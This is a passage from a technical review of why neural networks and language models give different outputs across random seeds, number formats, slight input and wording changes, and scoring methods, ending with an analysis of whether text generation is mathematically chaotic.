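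Networks with different weights can compute exactly the same outputs. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the outputs. Kwok and colleagues tested whether such reordering explained their barriers by rearranging one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could. The barriers did not shrink, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have given a different result.

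Most of these differences don't show up in average accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each network got about 1,000 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and two networks typically disagreed on about 1,070. That number would have been zero if they had made exactly the same mistakes, and about 2,000 if they had never been wrong about the same image. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, accuracy varied by only 0.10 percentage points between runs, but two networks disagreed on about 21 percent of the images.

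Language models behave similarly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pre-training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The paper measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, κ = (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. On two of the tests, kappa settled at about 0.5. With four equally common options, c is 25 percent, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. These small models get many questions wrong, and stronger models might agree more often simply because they answer more questions correctly.

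Occasionally a seed also changes the average accuracy. Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in loss during training and ended with unusual accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) shows that the next-token probabilities of these two models were much further from those of the other seeds.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds for each size in the same collection to see when the differences develop. They measured the KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities:

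1. For about the first 16 steps, the models gave all tokens nearly equal probability and changed little.
2. Until about step 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each word is.
3. From then until about step 2,000, they began to use the context and quickly grew apart, even though each was still improving.
4. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

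After training, the models' predictions were most similar for common words and for grammatical words such as "the". For rare words, their predictions differed more than they had before training. Comparing average loss would not show this, because the loss fell almost throughout training.

Longer training also makes models' writing more alike. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers trained to tell which model had produced a text could distinguish models that differed only in data order or initial weights, but these differences shrank as training continued to a trillion tokens. Models still don't usually become identical, and the remaining differences can affect research results. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra stage of training on models with 3 billion parameters, using three seeds. For each category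 of practical task, the effect had the same direction with every seed. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher with only one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain.

Accuracy on familiar data is also a poor predictor of how far runs will differ on unfamiliar data. *Sherpa* (2026) describes a language model trained to teach other models. Across three seeds, its students' test scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on material like that used in training and 2.6 points on other material. Three runs are too few to establish that the spread is really larger on other material.

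There is stronger reason for caution about certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to an input will change the network's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether the seeds that do best on one test set also do best on another. They generally did for handwritten digits, but for a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation between the two sets of scores was as low as 31 percent. Someone who trains many networks and keeps the most robust one may therefore be choosing one that merely did well on that particular test.

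## How far can a tiny change of input alter the output of a fixed network?

Suppose an operator has removed every source of variation discussed so far. The weights are fixed, the kernels always add in the same order, and the model uses greedy decoding. The same prompt will then always give the same answer, but a slightly different prompt may give a completely different one.

The smallest change a user can make to a prompt is one character, but researchers can make much smaller changes inside the network. The forward pass begins by replacing each token with a list of several thousand numbers, called its embedding, and researchers can change those numbers by any amount the number format can represent. Most of the mathematics of sensitivity deals with changes of this kind.

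### Measures of sensitivity

Let f be the function that a network computes from its input numbers x. The Jacobian, J(x), is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output i changes when input j changes and the other inputs stay the same. For a small step of size ε in a direction v, where v has length 1:

f(x + εv) ≈ f(x) + εJ(x)v

For a unit vector v, the length of J(x)v, where J(x) is the network's Jacobian at input x, is the absolute directional condition number. It gives the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change for very small steps in the direction v. For example, if f(a, b) = (3a, 0.5b), a step of 0.01 in a moves the output by 0.03 and the same step in b moves it by 0.005, so the condition numbers are 3 and 0.5. The largest value over all directions, 3 here, is the Jacobian's largest singular value.

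A Jacobian describes the network near one input, while a Lipschitz bound covers all inputs. A function has a Lipschitz bound K if, for every pair of inputs:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖

The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant, which is also 3 in the example. The function x² has no such K, because its slope grows without limit as x grows. According to *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025), standard attention has no such K over all inputs either.

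### How growth compounds over layers

A small difference between two inputs can become large in a deep network because growth compounds from layer to layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. If each layer made the difference 1.2 times as large, the final difference would be about 342 times the original (1.2³²). With a factor of 1.5 it would be about 431,000 times the original, and with a factor of 0.9 it would shrink to about 3 percent of the original.

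Lipschitz bounds multiply in the same way, but the product is often far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer maps (a, b) to (3a, 0.5b) and the next maps (a, b) to (0.5a, 3b). Each has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the product is 9. Together they compute (1.5a, 1.5b), which has a constant of 1.5, because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first layer stretches.

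Newhouse and colleagues modified the transformer, the design behind most language models, to have a finite Lipschitz bound, which is an upper limit on the ratio of output change to input change. They trained versions with 145 million parameters. A version with a bound below 10 reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the constraints until their model matched the ordinary one's accuracy, its bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. The model stayed far from that worst case on a batch of 393,000 tokens, where the largest number inside it was 160, compared with 148,480 inside the ordinary model. The bound is therefore almost useless for predicting how the network usually responds to a small change. The exact Lipschitz constant would be more informative, but it is computationally hard to find.

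### Order and chaos in random networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out when small differences grow in a simple type of network with random weights. Each neuron in their model adds up its weighted inputs and a random constant, called a bias, then applies a function φ to the total. Whether two nearby inputs move apart depends on one number:

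χ₁ = σ_w² ∫ [φ′(√q* z)]² Dz

Here σ_w sets the typical size of the weights, φ′ is the slope of φ, and q* is the average squared total input to a neuron once the signal has settled, which often happens within four layers. The integral averages over z, drawn from the standard bell curve. χ₁ is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared size of a small difference. If χ₁ is 1.44, the difference itself grows by a factor of about 1.2 per layer.

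Nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer if χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and move apart if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so with tanh χ₁ can't exceed σ_w², and chaos requires σ_w to be above 1. Larger biases favour order because they add the same numbers to the signals from both inputs.

The logarithm of χ₁ is related to the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Chaos is usually defined by separation over an unlimited number of steps, but a forward pass ends after the last layer, so Poole and colleagues call its behaviour "transient chaos".

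This sensitivity is also useful. In a deep ordered network, different inputs end up looking almost the same, whereas chaotic networks can compute much more complicated functions. This may partly explain why Newhouse and colleagues' tightly limited model was less accurate. But the theory covers very wide networks with random weights and no attention, so it can't show whether a trained language model is ordered or chaotic.

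### Three regimes in trained language models

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured sensitivity in two trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mainly in FP32. They changed the input embedding by a small amount ε and recorded how far the network's final internal state moved, just before the model turns it into logits. They then divided that distance by ε. With exact arithmetic, this ratio would settle at the directional condition number as ε became smaller. With rounded arithmetic, they found three regimes:

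- In the constant regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays identical to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the change survives but rounding errors dominate the result.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh rounding, and the output responds roughly as the Jacobian predicts.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Jacobian's singular values ranged from 615 down to almost zero. When the input change had size ε = 0.1, directions with larger singular values generally produced larger changes in the output. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, this pattern largely disappeared, and even directions with a singular value near zero produced large output changes relative to the input change. The largest input change that left every bit of the output unchanged was also about 10⁻¹⁰ in all 4,096 directions tested.

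The direction of the change hardly matters at this scale because of rounding. Neighbouring FP32 numbers just above 1 are a thousand times further apart than 10⁻¹⁰, so a change this small can become much larger if it alters how one number rounds, and it can then affect rounding in later layers. Using BF16 or the more precise FP64 moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them.

Islam and colleagues also increased ε in a long series of minute steps and divided the movement of the output at each step by the size of the step. They call this ratio "instability":

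| Model and prompts | Median instability | Mean instability | Largest movement of the output | Logit margin, mean / smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general questions | 0 | 8.84 million | 0.0146 | 0.5351 / 0.5035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests | 0 | 3.78 million | 0.000102 | 0.6175 / 0.6175 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, general questions | 0 | 263,000 | 0.000343 | 0.9767 / 0.9767 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, harmful requests | 0 | 676,000 | 0.000292 | 0.6196 / 0.6196 |

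The median instability is zero because most steps did not change the output. The mean is huge because a few steps did, and instability is the change in output divided by the size of the step, which was extremely small. Suppose each step is 10⁻¹¹ and one step in ten moves the output by 0.0001. The instability is ten million at that step and zero at the other nine, so the median is zero and the mean is one million.

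In another experiment, Islam and colleagues adjusted the embedding of the France prompt until the top two tokens had almost equal logits. They tested grids of points around it, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and recorded which token had the higher logit at each point. The top token differed in 15 to 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring points, and each grid contained about 800 separate regions. With exact arithmetic, the boundary between the two tokens should be smooth at this scale.

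### Would these jumps change an answer?

These results show that rounding makes the network's function jagged at a very small scale, but they are weak evidence that a language model's answers are chaotic. The ties on the grid were constructed, so the 16 percent rate applies only where two tokens are already almost tied. As with changes in batch size, a token with a clear lead remains the top choice. In the series of minute steps, which had no constructed ties, the margins barely moved, and in three of the four groups of prompts the mean and smallest margins were the same to four decimal places.

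The steps were also finer than the precision of the numbers they changed. A change of 10⁻¹⁰ spread evenly over 4,096 numbers alters each one by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹². Near 0.01, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so rounding would usually erase the change to a number of that size. Many neighbouring points on the grid may therefore have been stored as almost or exactly the same input.

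Islam and colleagues' last experiment suggests that the underlying function is much smoother than individual measurements imply. One measurement gave a condition number above 900, although the largest singular value was 615. When they repeated the measurement with small random changes to the input and averaged 100 results, the estimate settled near 600. They also suggest that numerical chaos explains why teams of AI agents often fail, but they ran no experiment with such teams.

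Studies differ on where in the network small changes grow. Islam and colleagues describe an "avalanche" in the early layers. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters mostly reduced a small change and later layers enlarged it. But their published example changes single numbers in the internal state for one short input, "Cats are animals". The changes, of 0.01 or 1 percent, were also far larger than 10⁻¹⁰, so the two studies may describe different regimes.

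### Typing errors and word order

Replacing a word usually changes the embeddings by far more than 10⁻⁸, so rounding is unlikely to be the main reason why wording matters. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used the same mathematics of slopes to study prompts that mean the same thing. If two such prompts produce internal states h₀ and h₁ at some layer, and p is the probability of a given next token, then approximately:

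|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log p(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor on the right is the steepest slope of log p at h₀, and the second is the distance between the two states. In Llama3.2-3B, the slope was smaller in later layers, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, so the limit on the difference rose. When Liu and Chu made the two states equal at one layer, the model became less sensitive to wording, which is good evidence that the distance matters.

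The size of the limit is weaker evidence because the formula is accurate only for small distances, and a high upper limit doesn't mean that the actual difference is large. Internal states can also grow as they pass through a network, regardless of the wording. Li and colleagues found growth of 8 to 32 percent per layer in their Qwen model, which may explain part of the increase to 70.

Liu and Chu also compared types of edits in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Rearranging the tokens of an instruction moved the internal states further than replacing a word with a synonym. Typing errors moved them further than changes in spacing, capitalization or punctuation, and paraphrasing a few words moved them least.

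Typing errors also reduce the accuracy of large models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10 percent of the words in four benchmarks for *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. When they replaced characters with neighbouring keys, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent. With the model's reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 percent. Swapping adjacent letters reduced accuracy less, to 85.8 percent with reasoning mode off and 81.8 percent with it on.

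Adding phrases such as "um" or "you know" had almost no effect on the open models that Zhu and colleagues tested. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5 percent with clean text, 84.0 percent with these phrases, 70.6 percent with wrong-key typos and 56.9 percent with swapped letters. The researchers attribute the difference to how software divides text into tokens. A correctly spelled word is often a single familiar token, but a misspelling such as "porblem" can break into several unusual ones, so a small edit to the text can greatly change the network's input. The added phrases leave the original tokens intact.

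Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable. Damaged numbers were the main cause of failure on the mathematics problems. A wrong digit can change the question, and then no reader could recover the original answer from that number alone.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Some of the largest reported effects come from formatting. Test prompts often include a few solved examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between these examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with "?", but its average was 69.3 percent, so the worst result was unusual. Larger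 models were not always less sensitive to the separator. On a test of common sense, the gap was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29 for the 8-billion one.

A score can fall even when the answers are no worse, because the scoring program may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models with five prompt formats and found that much of the difference in accuracy was linked to whether a program could extract the answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scoring rules with a language model that judged whether each answer had the right meaning. Gemma-2 was given the same science questions in 12 prompt templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points with the usual rule, which compares the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.5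 points with the judge.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts comes largely from the scoring method. This is convincing for average scores, but less so for individual answers. When people checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, 27 percent were answered correctly under some of the 12 prompt templates and incorrectly under others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48 percent.

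Damaged text still affects results even with better scoring. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to the wording lowered accuracy by 6.9 percent of its original value for GPT-5-nano and 22.3 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

### The worst case

Testing a network with random typing errors shows how it responds to ordinary mistakes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make the network give a wrong answer. A network can be stable under almost every small change and still have a few directions in which a small change has a large effect. A deliberate search may find those directions even though random tests will probably miss them.

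A low Lipschitz bound can rule out such attacks up to a certain size. If the bound is K, a change of size d moves each logit by at most Kd. As with rounding errors, the choice then can't change if the top logit leads by more than 2Kd. With K = 10 and a lead of 1, no change smaller than 0.05 can alter the choice. With K = 10²⁶⁴, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁵, so it is useless, though the network may still be hard to fool.

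Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers, both about 45 percent accurate on unaltered photographs. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. As the adversarial changes to the photographs grew larger, the classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy.

### Predicting the answer to a similar prompt

Someone who has seen a model answer a question correctly might expect it to answer a reworded version correctly too. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested this with 13 models, four benchmarks and deterministic decoding. They wrote several versions of each question and filtered out those whose meaning had changed. For factual questions, they labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table compares the answer to the original wording with the most common label across all the wordings:

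| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common label | Questions where the two labels differ | Questions with at least two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA (facts) | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

As with changes of number format, gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. Larger models were generally more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning had the opposite effect in GPT-5.4 when the input contained typing errors, so reasoning may help with unfamiliar phrasing but not with misspelled words.

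These figures probably overstate the effect of wording a little. People who checked a sample of the question pairs agreed that only 92 to 98 percent had exactly the same meaning. GPT-4.1 also ran on a hosted service, where answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Neither problem seems large enough to explain differences on 30 percent of questions.

The general content of an answer is easier to predict than whether it is correct. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked both models each of 15 questions about bird flu 30 times in its original wording and 30 times in each of five rewordings. They used software to rate how similar the answers were in meaning, and the average scores were between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both repeated and reworded questions.

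These scores are less impressive than they look, because two texts with no measured similarity score 0.5 on this scale, and two long answers can score highly even if they disagree on one important fact. GPT-5 even seemed more consistent when the question was reworded than when it was repeated. This is probably because the repeated test compared single answers, while the reworded test compared averages of 30 answers, and averaging removes most of the random variation.

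Even if a network repeatedly gives the same correct answer to one wording of a question, a user who phrases it differently may get a wrong answer. A tester therefore has to try many wordings. If 20 randomly chosen wordings all give correct answers, as many as 14 percent of all wordings could still give wrong ones, at the 95 percent confidence level.

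## Is text generation chaotic?

Ordinary text generation fits the mathematical definition of chaos badly, although writers often use chaos to explain the variation in language models' answers. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, 2025) argues that "the chaotic dynamics of deep neural networks" amplify rounding noise into unpredictable behaviour. A modified kind of generation fits the definition much better, and experiments on it show that even a chaotic model can repeat its output exactly.

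### What chaos means

A chaotic system is deterministic and stays within bounds, but it never settles into a repeating cycle, and states that start close together move apart exponentially on average. A standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of an insect population. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x), where r is fixed. With r = 3.2, almost every starting value leads to a cycle between about 0.513 and 0.799. With r = 4, almost every starting value gives a sequence that never repeats, and a small difference between two sequences doubles at each step on average. Two sequences that start 0.0001 apart usually have little in common after about 13 steps.

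The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this growth. If two states start a tiny distance d₀ apart and are dₜ apart after t steps, then:

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (d₀ → 0) (1/t) ln(dₜ / d₀)

Nearby states separate when λ is positive and converge when it is negative. The logistic map with r = 4 has λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive exponent alone does not make a system chaotic. A program that doubles a number at every step has the same exponent, but its numbers grow without limit.

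While the difference remains small, dₜ is about d₀e^(λt), so it reaches a size D after about ln(D/d₀)/λ steps. If λ = 0.3, differences grow by about 35 percent per step. If two runs count as separated once they differ by D = 0.01, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶, typical of rounding in the 64-bit format FP64, takes about 107 steps to separate them. BF16 can round a number just above 1 by 0.004, which is enough to separate the runs in only about three steps.

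Extra precision delays separation but doesn't prevent it. With λ = 0.3, each additional decimal digit delays it by fewer than eight steps. In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the same sensitivity in a simple model of air currents. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) explains that this sensitivity limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however good the measurements are.

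### Why ordinary text generation fits badly

The definition of chaos requires arbitrarily small differences, but text consists of separate tokens. With greedy decoding, a small difference in the logits usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so the next input is the same. If the difference changes the token, the texts immediately differ by a whole token, with no intermediate sizes at which exponential growth could be measured.

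Small differences can also survive in the KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens, and could in principle grow there. But Chu and colleagues found that these differences stayed flat until the first different token and then jumped.

Another difficulty is that chaos theory usually describes a system whose state has a fixed number of dimensions and can return close to an earlier value. In ordinary generation, the state is the whole text so far, which gets longer at every step. Farid points out that the state can therefore never repeat, and that any claim about cycles in generated text concerns only the most recent tokens.

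If a program keeps only the last k tokens, greedy decoding on a repeatable system must eventually enter a cycle. There are only finitely many possible windows of k tokens, so one must recur, and the output repeats from there. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so with a window of one token it must start repeating within 151,936 steps. With a window of 1,000 tokens there are about 10⁵¹⁸² possible windows, so the guarantee has no practical use.

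Having finitely many states doesn't by itself settle whether text generation is chaotic, because a computer that simulates the logistic map also has finitely many states and must eventually repeat. Researchers can still estimate the map's Lyapunov exponent because a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ can grow through many sizes before it becomes large, whereas differences between tokens have no such range of sizes.

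In practice, greedy decoding often falls into a cycle long before it has to, repeating a phrase until it reaches the length limit. Sampling can break such a loop. If the loop's next token has a single rival whose logit is lower by Δ, the chance of leaving the loop at that step is about e^(−Δ/T) when the temperature T is low. With Δ = 2, the exact chance is 12 percent at temperature 1 and 1.8 percent at temperature 0.5. When Farid ran GPT-2, an older model, at a temperature of 0.55, one text got stuck in two loops, each for more than a hundred tokens, before escaping. Each repetition also tends to raise the probability that the model assigns to continuing the phrase, which widens the gap up to a limit.

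Repetition of this kind is the opposite of chaos, but longer, more varied texts could still be chaotic. According to Farid's November 2026 review, nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation.

### Networks that feed back numbers

Chaos is much easier to define in a recurrent network, where the neurons' outputs at one step become inputs at the next without being converted to tokens. In 1988, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed that large recurrent networks with random connections become chaotic when the gain, which sets the strength of the connections, exceeds a critical value. Their result doesn't show that trained networks are chaotic.

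Some recent methods make language models work in a similar way. In Soft Thinking, the model can take a blend of tokens as input to its next reasoning step instead of a single token. If it gives "is" a probability of 60 percent and "was" 40 percent, its next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "is" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "was". A slightly different probability gives a slightly different blend, so small differences can pass from one step to the next.

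Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simple loop of this kind. The model receives a fixed chat prompt followed by a single blended embedding, x. It computes the next-token probabilities, and the new blend replaces x:

F(x) = Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ, where p = softmax(z(x) / T)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i and z(x) is the list of logits. The input never gets longer, so the same function applies at every step. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state is a list of 896 numbers. This system is of the same general type as the logistic map, and its Lyapunov exponent is well defined.

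### How temperature and steering produce chaos

The derivative of F determines whether a small difference grows in one step. For a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output, Jones wrote it as a product:

DF(x) = (1/T) × Σₚ × J(x)

J(x) is the Jacobian of the network itself and describes how the final internal state changes with x. Σₚ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities. It is large when several tokens with very different embeddings have similar probabilities, so a slight change in the logits moves the blend a long way. It is close to zero when one token has almost all the probability.

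If there are only two tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the size of Σₚ is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between their embeddings. If their logits differ by 1, then p(1 − p)/T is 0.0005 at T = 0.1, about 0.20 at T = 1, and 0.025 at T = 10. Chaos is most likely at intermediate temperatures, because a low temperature makes p(1 − p) small by giving one token nearly all the probability, and a high temperature makes 1/T small. In four long series of tests without steering, Jones found chaos at temperatures from about 0.6 to 1.9.

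Jones also proved that the loop can't be chaotic above a certain temperature, because every difference then shrinks. But he estimates that this threshold is 2,700 or more, over a thousand times the highest temperature at which chaos appeared without steering. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding with a memory of one token, which has to repeat. This argument doesn't cover near-ties between tokens, where the derivative can be very large even at a low temperature.

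The other setting was activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state while it runs. Jones made the main vector from the difference between the model's average internal states for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. In the most detailed tests, the vector was 6 to 8 percent as long as a typical internal state.

A fixed vector has no slope, so it can change the derivative only by altering the probabilities and the network's internal state. The probabilities mattered more. In chaotic loops, the step from the final internal state to the new blend stretched differences about 13 times as much as in nearly unsteered loops at the same temperature, while stretching in the rest of the network hardly changed. The vector's philosophical meaning made little difference. On one grid of settings, the vector made 6.8 percent of the loops chaotic, and three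 random vectors of the same length made 7.6 to 12.5 percent chaotic.

### How strong is the evidence for chaos in this loop?

Jones called a loop chaotic if its measured exponent was above 0.001 and it showed no cycle of up to 32 steps. By this test, 30 percent of 262,144 combinations of temperature and steering strength produced chaotic loops. Jones normally let each loop settle for 300 steps, then tested it for only 300 more. When Jones followed a random sample of 192 loops classed as chaotic for 100,000 steps, 49 eventually fell into a cycle. The other 143 did not, but no finite test can establish that they never will. Jones has computer-assisted proofs that three of the repeating cycles exist, but no proof that any loop is chaotic.

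The way chaos develops is stronger evidence. Along one line of settings, a three-step cycle turned into a six-step cycle, then a twelve-step cycle, and so on until chaos began. The gaps between successive doublings shrank by a factor that approached Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.6692, and the last measured ratio was 4.6688. The same constant appears in the logistic map and many other systems. Rounding noise is very unlikely to produce this pattern, so these loops are probably chaotic in the mathematical sense.

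The result extends beyond one small model. Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models without mixture-of-experts layers, and a steered model with 70 billion parameters was chaotic at about a fifth of the settings on one grid. Calling any of these models "chaotic" without specifying the prompt and settings would still be misleading. All 19 prompts that Jones tried on Qwen2.5-0.5B led to chaos at some settings, but which settings did so depended largely on the prompt.

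The chaos isn't always visible in the text, which shows only the most likely token at each step. Jones found 182 chaotic loops along another line of settings, and in 65 of them the most likely tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps. In one, a cycle of seven tokens repeated while the probability of the last token varied irregularly between 23.5 and 25.4 percent.

### A chaotic loop that repeats exactly

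Jones then tested whether chaos makes a model harder to reproduce. He chose 192 chaotic loops, 192 periodic loops (those that settle into a cycle) and 64 that his test had not classified. He ran each loop twice in FP64 from the same starting state, changing only the batch layout (the set of requests that the GPU processed together) between runs, which introduced tiny rounding differences.

The text changed in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of the 192 periodic ones. Jones also counted loops whose internal states moved more than 1 percent apart, and repeated the test on larger models:

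| Model | Chaotic loops that separated | Periodic loops that separated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In the smallest model, the chaotic loops separated at about the time predicted from their Lyapunov exponents. The median time was 0.91 times the prediction.

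When Jones kept the matrix sizes fixed, all 448 pairs of runs matched bit for bit, including every chaotic pair. A chaotic loop amplifies existing differences, so a chaotic run can be repeated exactly if there are no differences to amplify. The operator has to remove every difference, however, whereas a periodic loop usually corrects small ones by itself.

Jones also added small differences deliberately. Unexpectedly, more than 10 percent of the periodic loops separated when the difference was 10⁻⁹ or larger. He suggests that these loops may have moved to a different cycle, since several cycles can exist at the same settings, but he didn't check.

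Karelin and colleagues' description fits the chaotic loops in this experiment, which amplified rounding noise into different text. But these runs used FP64, and language models usually run in BF16. In BF16, nearly all the pairs, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps. BF16 rounding is so coarse that it hardly matters whether a loop tends to amplify or reduce small differences.

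### Does chaos change answers?

Jones's loop has a fixed prompt and a memory of one blended token, so it can't reason toward an answer. To test whether similar effects change real answers, Jones ran Soft Thinking on 96 additions of two-digit numbers, once with each problem alone and once alongside three others. With Qwen2.5-0.5B at temperature 1, the batch layout changed 56 percent of the answers, while under ordinary greedy decoding it changed none. Soft Thinking worked badly at this temperature, and the model got only 23 of the 96 answers right when each problem ran alone. At temperature 2.5, the model got 90 right and the layout changed no answers.

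In a further test on new additions in BF16, Jones replaced the model's stored results and logits before every soft step with those from a reference run, so that rounding differences could not build up. This reduced the share of changed answers from 47% to 0.8%. The test was exploratory, but it is good evidence that feedback from step to step caused most of the changes.

Jones ran Qwen2.5-7B on 256 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K, in batches of 16 and of 8. With Soft Thinking, changing the batch size changed the answers to 21 percent of the problems. When Jones fed back only the most likely token at each step of the same procedure, 17.6 percent changed, which is not a statistically clear difference. The procedure itself may therefore cause more of the changes than the blended embeddings do, especially as it got only 22 to 30 percent of the answers right. Ordinary greedy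 reasoning got 89 percent right, and only 2.3 percent of its answers changed.

Three models trained to reason at length changed more of their answers, between 10 and 29 percent under Soft Thinking or ordinary sampling. But almost all of these changes were on problems where at least one run reached its token limit. When both runs finished, the answer changed in only three of 957 comparisons. A run that stops at the limit may give whatever answer it has reached by then, so a small difference in length can change the result.

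Jones found no sign that chaos makes answers less accurate. He gave Qwen2.5-7B 4,000 multiplication problems and separately tested whether each problem's prompt led to chaos in the soft loop. Ordinary sampled answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate for the chaotic prompts. After he accounted for the problems' difficulty, they were 0.15 points more accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to 1.7. This is expected from the formula for the derivative, because a hard problem tends to spread the model's probability over several tokens, which makes Σₚ larger and a correct answer less likely.

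### Claims that reasoning models are chaotic

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in ordinary greedy decoding. They added a random change of total size 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the prompt embeddings of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. As the model wrote its answer, they compared its internal states with those from the unchanged prompt.

In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens. While the tokens matched, the distance between the runs' internal states could even shrink, which gives a negative Lyapunov exponent. When a token differed, the distance jumped. An exponential curve generally fitted the measurements poorly, and Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably estimate the overall exponent because tokens are discrete. They still describe the jumps as a sign of chaos.

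The experiment shows that a very small change can eventually lead to a different answer, but this doesn't meet the definition of chaos. Near-ties would produce the same long wait and sudden jump without any exponential growth.

Another experiment by Jaca and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They limited the model's attention to a window of recent tokens. With windows of intermediate size, the two runs produced the same tokens until the altered prompt had left the window, and they never diverged after that. In a chaotic system, the difference would have kept growing after its cause was gone. With a large window, the model uses the altered prompt again for every new token, so the change can affect a near-tie at any step. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the change forward, and their results support this.

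They also report that the internal states follow patterns similar to those of known chaotic systems. For example, a text may briefly return close to an earlier part of its path and then move away. These patterns are consistent with chaos but can't establish it, since ordinary text also returns to earlier phrases and topics.

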